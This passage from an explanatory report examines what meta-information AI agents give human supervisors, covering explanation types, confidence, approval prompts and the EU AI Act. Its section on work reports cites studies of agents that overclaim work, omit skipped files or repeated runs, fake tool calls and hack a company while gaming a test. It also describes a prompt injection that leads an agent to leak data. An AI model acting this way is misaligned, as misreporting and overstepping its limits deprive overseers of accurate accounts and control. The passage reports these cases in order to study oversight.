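Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit questions about written arguments. A student can compare an explanation of an argument with the text itself, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The LSAT explanations probably also helped because the researchers had asked the model for a sentence or two about every option, so a student could notice when the case for another option was stronger. The probabilities were less useful because the model often gave a very high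 probability to a wrong answer.

The comparison between tasks is only suggestive, because the AI models also differed and the groups in the puzzle experiment did not all see the same puzzles. The LSAT experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show how much students gained over working alone.

People also need some knowledge of a subject to check an explanation. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested four common kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and predicting which trees cover a piece of land. They tested whether the explanations helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain and calibrate their trust in it. On the forest task, which people knew less about, many of the explanations did none of these. A chart showing that altitude drove the prediction is little use to someone who doesn't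 know which trees grow at high altitude.

### Four kinds of explanation for the same loans

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared kinds of explanation on a task close to the loan officer's. They had 288 people decide whether to approve eight loan applications, after eight practice applications with feedback. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Each of the other four groups saw all of this and one kind of explanation:

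- three similar past applications
- a chart of Shapley values
- an if-then rule
- three counterfactual versions of the application

Cau and Spano tested several hypotheses, so they used a strict threshold for significance. By that standard, no kind of explanation improved accuracy, though counterfactuals came closest, followed by Shapley values. In a further exploratory analysis, counterfactuals helped more when the AI was wrong, which is when a supervisor most needs help. Yet people rated counterfactuals harder to understand than the Shapley chart, so a designer who relied on those ratings might have rejected the more useful explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an experiment on teams of people and agents, also reports benefits from counterfactuals, along with shortcomings of confidence scores.

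People in Cau and Spano's experiment followed the AI significantly more often when its confidence was high. But the researchers had chosen the applications so that the AI was right on only two of the four with high confidence and three of the four with low confidence. The confidence figure was a score from 0 to 100 that they calculated from the model's epistemic uncertainty, not an estimate of the AI's chance of being right. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a well-calibrated confidence figure would help people.

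### Judgements of fairness

Binns and colleagues tested whether their four styles of explanation affected people's sense of justice. In one experiment, 325 people judged 12 fictional decisions, such as refused loans and frozen bank accounts. Each person saw either a single style throughout or no explanation. They rated whether the process was fair, whether the factors were appropriate and whether the person deserved the outcome. The style of explanation generally made no significant difference to these ratings.

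In a second experiment, 65 people saw all four styles for the same applicant, as if four lenders or insurers had each refused the deal the applicant wanted. This time, people rated the process as less fair and the factors as less appropriate when the explanation was a similar past case than when it showed what would have to change for a different decision. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see one style repeatedly get used to it and pay more attention to the facts of each case. A loan officer who uses the same display every day is more like the people in the first experiment, so differences that appear only in direct comparison may matter little at work.

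Dodge and colleagues had 160 people each judge six predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend. Each person saw one style of explanation. Changing only the defendant's race would have reversed two of the six predictions. Sensitivity explanations exposed this dependence on race better than global weights did. Case-based explanations also seemed to expose it better than global weights, although the evidence was weaker. They did so less directly, by showing that only a small majority of defendants with the same details had the predicted outcome.

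Dodge and colleagues found that a sensitivity explanation lowered fairness ratings only among people who thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought using race was acceptable or had no firm view. Participants also tended to rate predictions with case-based explanations as less fair overall, but this difference was only marginally significant.

Neither Binns and colleagues nor Dodge and colleagues measured whether explanations improved people's decisions. A low fairness rating can mean that the explanation was unconvincing or that it exposed a real fault. In Dodge and colleagues' experiment, people who already trusted machine learning gave predictions even higher fairness ratings when they saw a global explanation. A lender that chose the explanation with the highest ratings could therefore end up with one that makes unfair decisions harder to notice.

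### Kinds of information that researchers have hardly compared

Most comparisons involve confidence, influential inputs or similar cases. Cau and Spano write that the benefits and limits of rules and counterfactuals are largely unexplored. Experiments usually present historic performance as a single accuracy figure for all cases, as Lai and Tan's did. A success rate for cases like the present one has been tested much less against the other kinds of information.

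None of these experiments tested a warning that the input was unfamiliar. Researchers usually draw test cases from the same collection as the training data, so they would have to add unfamiliar cases to test such a warning. They would also need enough familiar cases to find out whether false alarms make people reject correct answers.

The studies also cover a narrow range of participants and tasks. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had novice participants and seven used a simulated AI. Experts may check explanations better, but they may also have firmer opinions that a message is less likely to change.

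Comparing all seven kinds on the same decisions would take a large experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, researchers need about 1,250 independent decisions in each of the two groups they compare. Each group in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment made 200 decisions. An experiment with one group for each kind of information, and an eighth that saw only the agent's answer, would need 10,000 decisions, or ten each from 1,000 people. It would actually need more, because decisions by the same person are not independent.

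## Where the seven kinds overlap and what they omit

Researchers have to agree on how to classify messages before they can compare kinds of information, and some messages are hard to classify. In the census experiment, the message "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one" gave the model's own probability for the person, so by its source it was a confidence figure. Zhang and colleagues chose the wording because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Cancro and colleagues file the message under historic performance, as if it were a count of past results.

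Participants also saw real counts in the same form (how many people in ten with each attribute earned more than $50,000), so they could easily have taken both figures for counts.

The wording probably did little harm in this experiment, because the model's probabilities matched actual outcomes. It could do more harm at the bank, where the loan formula gives the high earner with six missed payments a 99% chance of repaying. With the same wording, the officer would read "correct 10 times out of 10 on applicants similar to this one", although the bank has no records of anyone similar. A real track record would contain no cases, which would warn the officer.

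The distinction matters because a track record misleads when the past cases are too few, too old or unlike the present one, while a self-estimate misleads when the agent has misunderstood the case.

### Identical cases and sensor reports

Case-based information can overlap with historic performance. Cancro and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that historic performance is an aggregate, while case-based information presents key cases. But they classify Dodge and colleagues' explanations as case-based, as Dodge and colleagues do, even though these explanations gave an aggregate. They gave the percentage of past defendants with exactly the same details as the current defendant who had the predicted outcome.

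Suppose eight past applicants had the same income, missed payments and years in the job as the present one, and five of them repaid. The formula gives the same answer for the same inputs, so it would have recommended approval for all eight and been right about five. The percentage who repaid is therefore also the agent's success rate on identical cases, with a 95% interval of 31% to 86%. If the eight were in the training data, that rate is probably slightly too high, because the developers fitted the formula to them. If there were only one identical applicant, "100% repaid" would give the supervisor the same information as describing that single example.

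The sensor report in Wang, Pynadath and Hill's robot experiment is harder to classify. Cancro and colleagues count it as influence, presumably because it shows which inputs the robot was using. But it doesn't show how much each reading counted, and is simply evidence about the building, which a participant could weigh without hearing the robot's assessment. The difference matters if the camera is broken, because "the camera counted most towards my assessment" would still be true, while "there are no gunmen inside" could be false.

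### Source and truth condition

These cases become clearer if the supervisor asks what the agent computed any given message from and what would make that message false.

| Kind | Computed from | False if |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based information | Individual past records and a measure of distance | A record is wrong, or a case described as the closest is not |
| Sensitivity | The agent's answers to changed inputs | The stated change does not change the answer |
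| Influence | The agent's outputs or internal values, usually against a baseline | The same calculation gives different contributions |
| Confidence or risk | The agent's own estimate for this case | Answers at that level are right more or less often than stated |
| Historic performance | Counted results of past cases | The count is wrong or leaves out relevant results |
| Uncertainty | Disagreement between versions of the agent, or distance from the training data | The versions agree more or less than stated, or the distance is wrong |
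| Logic rationale | The rules that ran, an imitation of them, or generated text | The stated reason made no difference to the answer |

By this test, the "N times out of 10" message counts as confidence, and the percentage of identical cases counts as historic performance. The sensor report fits none of the rows because it describes an input.

The bank could check sensitivity, influence, uncertainty and stated reasons without knowing whether anyone repaid a loan, so a formula that is wrong about most applicants could pass all four checks.

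The first question also helps an officer avoid counting the same evidence twice. An agent might report that it is "62% confident" and "correct 6 times out of 10 on similar applicants". If both figures come from the formula, the second only repeats the first in another form, but if the second comes from 128 correct recommendations among 200 past applicants, it is separate evidence that the agent's confidence is about right.

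### Other classifications

Lim and Dey studied devices that respond to sensor data and classified explanations by the question a user asks. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) applies these questions to machine learning. With "how to", the user asks what would have to change for a different answer, which is sensitivity. With "what if", the user chooses the change, and with "why not", the user asks why an expected answer did not occur. "Certainty" covers both confidence and uncertainty. "Why" covers both logic rationale and influence, because the answer can be a list of the rules that ran or of each input's contribution. The scheme is convenient for designing a menu of questions but less so for judging evidence, because two answers to the same question can come from very different sources.

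The scheme also includes three things that the seven kinds leave out or hide:

- The input values have their own category, so the sensor report has a place.
- Another category is the set of outputs the system can produce. The loan agent can only recommend approval or refusal, so an officer who knows this won't take an approval to mean that no more documents are needed.
- Certainty includes the prior probability, which is how common each outcome is before anyone looks at the case. With this figure, the officer could drop the assumption in the first loan calculation that repayment and default were equally likely.

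A longer version of Lim's list, which Weber and colleagues summarise, adds the situation that led to the decision. For example, when an agent reacts to a fault in an industrial process, some users want to know what the process normally looked like before the fault.

The *Explanation Ontology* by Chari and colleagues is a machine-readable classification with nine types of explanation. Four of them have no clear counterpart among the seven kinds:

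- Contextual explanations give information beyond the explicit inputs, such as facts about the user or the wider situation.
- Scientific explanations cite the studies behind a recommendation. One of these could have supplied the reason for MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children.
- Everyday explanations appeal to what the user already knows about the world.
- Simulation-based explanations show what would happen if the user followed the recommendation.

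Chari and colleagues interviewed three diabetes specialists, built a prototype treatment adviser and then observed how clinicians reasoned with it about a complex patient. The clinicians needed everyday and contextual explanations more than half the time. The study was small and did not test whether those explanations helped anyone catch a mistake. None of the ontology's nine explanation types is a statement of the agent's confidence or a warning about an unfamiliar input. A designer who followed the ontology could therefore explain a recommendation well without telling the clinician how likely it was to be wrong.

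Lee and See's older scheme for automation has three parts: purpose, process and performance. Process (how the system works) and performance (how well it does) together cover most of the seven kinds. None of the seven covers purpose, which is what the designers built the system to do. If a lender built its agent for car loans and a branch uses it for mortgages, the reported success rate may be accurate but apply to the wrong product. Purpose also determines what a "right" answer is, so a supervisor who sees "62%" needs to know whether it is the chance that the applicant will repay or the chance that the loan will make a profit.

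In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed three levels of information that robots and planning software could show the people who work with them. The first is the agent's current state, goals and plans. The second is its reasoning and the constraints it considered. The third is the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports an experiment in which people watched for threats in a virtual environment while monitoring a robot that carried supplies. They trusted the robot more and predicted its future state better when its display added expected resource use and arrival time to the first two levels. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit.

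Some of the improvement in prediction may have come from people reading the forecasts off the display, and higher trust is only good if the robot deserves it. Forecasts are still useful to a supervisor, because a robot may be right that it has chosen the best route but run out of power before it arrives. The seven kinds cover forecasts only partly, since a risk figure describes one possible harm and a stated reason may happen to mention a goal.

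### Reports on completed work

An agent that acts has to report what it did, what it left undone, which permissions it used and which instructions it broke, and none of the seven kinds covers these. Suppose the loan agent could also open customer files and send contracts. Its report "I approved the loan and sent the contract" might be true even if the agent skipped a credit check that failed to load or opened another customer's file.

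Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that coding agents gave to developers in real conversations. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record of the agent's work or went beyond what the record supported. They also sorted 339 claims from cases where a user challenged the agent and it admitted the fault, and found that 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. That share may not hold for false claims that users never noticed.

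Many of the misleading reports described work that was partly real. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong repository, so the change the developer was waiting for had not arrived. A supervisor who checked only the test results would have accepted the work.

Agents also leave work unfinished without mentioning it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files containing planted defects. The files were small enough for each model to read them all. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%).

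| Files and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32% |
| Agent missed files and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Agent missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Agent missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

In 80% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out incomplete reviews, so these rates may not apply to ordinary work.

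The agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from a proof-checking task whose defects were harder to find. Their reports were still more useful than false claims of a complete review, because a supervisor who knows that an agent skipped some files can ask someone to read them.

A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a method for training language models. After an adjustment for training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement of a recent human-designed method, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs, which inflated their results.

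Repeating runs and picking the best score can make a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. The recorded reasoning of both agents, Fable 5 and Sol, showed that they understood this. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both agents also barely acknowledged the earlier work they had built on. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups were "not directly untrue" in substance but left out facts a reader needed.

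Asking what would make a message false does not reveal such omissions, so the supervisor also has to decide in advance what the report must include, such as the number of runs and any files not opened, checks skipped or accounts used. A program outside the agent can fill in much of this from the record of the agent's actions.

The same record can be used to check what the agent writes. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record. The checker found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

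The agent must not be able to alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's analysis of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Training a model to admit violations

A record of actions shows which files an agent opened, but it may not show whether the agent followed an instruction that takes judgement to apply. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report when they break such instructions. After answering, the model receives a separate request for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects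 the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault does not reduce that reward.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required number after each sentence, but some sentences had a different number of words. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, because not every answer contained one. It would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of its answers, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

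According to OpenAI, almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A confession may therefore reveal a shortcut the agent knows it took, such as Fable 5's repeated runs, but not an error it cannot recognise. The experiments were small, and OpenAI presents them as a proof of concept.

### The limits the survey set itself

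Cancro and colleagues set out to cover decisions about single predictions and recommended actions, which is a fair reason for some of the omissions. An agent that has only recommended approving a loan, for example, has no completed work to report. Some of the missing context is also outside their scope because it does not come from the agent.

Another possible reply is that a work report is the agent's main output, not meta-information. The supervisor could then ask for the seven kinds of information about the report, such as how confident the agent is that it fixed a fault. This reply is less convincing, because a list of unopened files helps a supervisor decide whether to accept a review, which is what meta-information is for. Anyone who uses the seven kinds as a checklist for an agent that edits files or moves money should therefore add an eighth, an account of what the agent did and did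 not do, checked against a record that the agent cannot change.

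## Choosing what to show, when and in what form

A supervisor who has to accept or override an agent many times a day cannot study every kind of information each time. Cancro and colleagues recommend two above the rest: uncertainty, especially a warning that the input is unfamiliar, and sensitivity. They would present both graphically, before and during the task.

They argue that an agent that did well in testing may go wrong in use because its training data was too small or unlike the real conditions, or because its developers made poor assumptions about the setting. The agent often doesn't detect these problems, so the most useful messages expose a mismatch between the training data and the present case, or a wrong assumption in the agent's model.

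Some signals have to come from outside the agent's own judgement, because an agent that cannot recognise its ignorance may not report it. The agent gave the high earner with six missed payments a 99% chance of repaying, and only a separate detector flagged the file as unfamiliar. The effects of a recession would show up only in recent repayment figures.

How useful a sensitivity table is depends on what the supervisor knows. If the agent takes too little off an applicant's score for each missed payment, the table may show refusal starting at three missed payments when it should start at two. A loan officer who has seen many borrowers with two missed payments default might notice the error, but a new officer probably would not.

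Cancro and colleagues based their advice on reasoning about failures, not on experiments comparing messages. The experiments described earlier did not test warnings about unfamiliar inputs, and they gave only tentative support for reporting sensitivity.

### Form, interactivity and timing

An agent can present the same content in words, numbers or graphics. The loan agent could write "one more missed payment would have meant refusal", give its confidence as 62%, or draw a bar that ends just past the approval threshold. A cone on a map can show where a moving vehicle may go and how the uncertainty grows with distance.

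Wording can change how people understand a number. In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems about what a positive test result implies. The students reasoned correctly on about 16% of the problems when the information came as percentages and 46% when it came as counts. The bank's detector shows why:

- As percentages: 1% of applicants are unfamiliar, and the detector flags all of these and 5% of the others.
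- As counts: of 1,000 applicants, the detector flags 60, and 10 of those are unfamiliar.

An officer who reads the first version may think that a flagged applicant is almost certainly unfamiliar. The second version shows that five in six warnings are false alarms.

The gain is probably smaller for a single confidence figure, which needs no such calculation. Still, "50% accurate" largely stopped swaying Lai and Tan's participants once they read that it meant 5 right answers out of 10. Better wording can prevent a misreading, but it can't make up for a lack of time or knowledge, and none of the displays in Price's experiment on drug plans helped.

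An interactive message lets the supervisor change something and watch the result. The loan officer could enter the applicant's income without overtime and see the recommendation change to refusal. Cancro and colleagues also describe a game in which players could alter the agent's estimates of how other players would behave. Interaction lets supervisors test doubts they already have, if they have time.

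Timing determines what the supervisor can still do. Information given before an action can let the supervisor prevent it. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a firefighting robot that proposes and explains its next destination before driving there. Information given during a task can be updated as events unfold, as in the pilots' icing display. An explanation given afterwards, such as a reply to "Why did you do that?", comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent, but it may help the supervisor repair the damage or avoid a repeat.

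### When checking is worth the effort

Information that a supervisor ignores has no value, and checking takes time. A check is worth making when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *s* is the chance that the check would reveal this, *L* is the loss it would prevent and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose a call to the employer costs £10 of the officer's time and would expose one in ten future defaults, each costing £6,000. For the applicant with a 38% risk of default, the call prevents an expected loss of 0.38 × 0.1 × £6,000 = £228. For an ordinary applicant with a 1% risk, it prevents £6, so the officer should not phone. (This ignores good applicants whom the call might wrongly count against.)

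In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people make a similar choice when deciding whether to engage with an explanation. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment on offer all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. They suggest that explanations failed in some earlier studies because reading them saved people little effort in checking. That would fit the law-school questions in Cohen and colleagues' study, where students could compare the explanation directly with the text.

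The person who does the check often doesn't bear the loss. The check takes ten minutes of the officer's time, but the £6,000 loss falls on the bank. An officer whose manager counts only the number of files closed has little reason to phone, however clear the display is.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues offered a different explanation, arguing that people seldom weigh each recommendation and instead form general habits about when to follow the AI. To interrupt these habits, they tested three designs, which made people decide before seeing the AI's answer, ask for it, or wait for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more.

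A designer can combine the two approaches by making every check as easy as possible and forcing the supervisor to pause only where an error would be serious. A forced pause at every step would soon exhaust the patience supervisors need to check carefully.

### Adapting to the supervisor

Cancro and colleagues suggest that an agent should vary its messages according to how much its supervisor trusts it. They cite a proposal for automated vehicles to give more information to people who distrust the vehicle, without burdening those who already trust it highly. This would save attention, but it would give the least information to people who place high trust in an unreliable agent, who most need a warning. The agent's messages should depend on the gap between trust and reliability, which is harder to measure than trust alone.

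Supervisors' self-confidence matters too. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people read short summaries of company calls with analysts and predicted whether share prices would rise or fall. They then saw an AI's prediction, with a randomly assigned statement that the AI was 51% or 80% accurate. The table shows how often they switched to the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it.

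| Participant's self-confidence | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 45% |

People who were unsure of themselves followed an AI described as barely better than a coin toss more often than confident people followed an AI described as 80% accurate. Takayanagi and colleagues estimate that shaping self-confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%. The estimate compares decisions made at high and low confidence and assumes perfect control over confidence, which nobody has achieved.

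In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to bring people's confidence in line with their accuracy: having them consider why their answer might be wrong, having them think of it as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their past confidence had matched their results. The first and third worked when people made predictions without an AI, although people found the first more demanding and liked it less. In a later experiment with an AI, calibrating self-confidence reduced underreliance and improved performance, but did not reduce overreliance. Calibration seems to have helped people accept good advice more than reject bad advice.

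Such methods can end up steering the supervisor. Takayanagi and colleagues found that a summary's tone was related to readers' confidence even when the facts were the same, and they propose changing the tone to shape that confidence. A supervisor would not know that the text was written to make them less sure of themselves. An earlier system estimated whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right and adjusted the interface to match. Ma and colleagues warn that this kind of nudging may compromise people's autonomy, and report that some users doubted the system's estimate of their ability.

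There is also the practical objection that the supervisor stops working as an independent check if the display makes them more likely to follow the agent when it is wrong. An agent that gains from being accepted, like the one that earns a fee for each task, could use information about the supervisor's trust to find when the supervisor checks least. Feedback such as "you were right on 60% of the files where you felt 80% sure" is safer, because the officer can check it and decide what to do. The bank, not the agent, should control this feedback.

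### Approval requests in a long task

The supervisor's attention becomes the main constraint when a language-model agent takes hundreds of steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31 of the 105, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it can authorise anything hidden in the script.

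Developers' own data support this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. In a test that provides better evidence, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

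An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked only 943. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with the automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, the fall during a session is a strong reason to ask less often.

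#### What to show

When the agent does ask for approval, a more informative request can help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

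They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rule and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
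| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's rule and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the supporting events. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from organising them is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The organised screen also did no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

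Real supervisors would probably do worse, since they rarely see six unsafe requests in 12. They also couldn't spend 33 seconds on every step, which would take almost three hours for a 300-step task.

The agent should therefore stop for approval only before actions that matter. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified nearly a million agent actions and judged that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 300-step task would need two or three approvals. The agent could also reasonably stop before spending money, departing from an approved plan or leaving a sandbox, a restricted area where mistakes can do little harm. Some of the products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask for approval before the agent leaves its sandbox.

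Each approval request should contain the user's original restriction, the exact action and recipient, the effect and whether anyone can undo it, and any gap in the evidence. The earlier commands, outputs and written reasoning can stay in a log, with the request linking to the entries that support it. The supervisor should also be able to edit the action or redirect the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both options alongside approval and rejection.

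The statement of effects should come from a separate record of actions, because a compromised agent could write a harmless-looking summary. Hossain and colleagues' monitor builds such a record and marks a case as unknown when evidence is missing. In one test it detected 89% of 120 violations, so a supervisor can't treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety.

#### When the agent asks and when the user interrupts

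Agents also stop for reasons other than to ask permission. Anthropic's February study used a model to classify 500,000 times Claude Code stopped and 500,000 times users interrupted it. The most common reasons were as follows.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
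| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The agent asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it has some sense of when it needs help. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments. People most often interrupted to give it something it lacked or to correct it, and in those cases it had not stopped to ask. A supervisor therefore needs a short running account of the work as well as the agent's questions.

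Experienced users seem to work this way. They let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. The study doesn't show whether these interruptions caught the errors that mattered.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this information for systems it classes as high-risk. These include credit assessment systems, according to National Law Review, so the loan agent would probably be among them.

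The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers to design these systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover:

- the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- the measures for human oversight, including any that help people interpret the output
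- where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output
- when appropriate, its performance for particular groups and relevant facts about its training and test data.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

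Neither article explicitly requires a confidence figure for each case or a warning about an unfamiliar input. In practice, the duty in Article 14 may still require more than an overall accuracy of 87% stated in the manual, though a provider might argue that this is enough. An officer could hardly use an average to notice an anomaly in one application.

Knowing about automation bias is also a weak remedy on its own. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Anthropic's testers missed more of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. A warning to stay alert does not change the number of prompts, which is a design choice.

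These duties have not started yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Commission may limit the duties for some of those products where product law already gives equal protection.

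The rules generally apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that installs its loan agent before December 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore keep using it without meeting these requirements.
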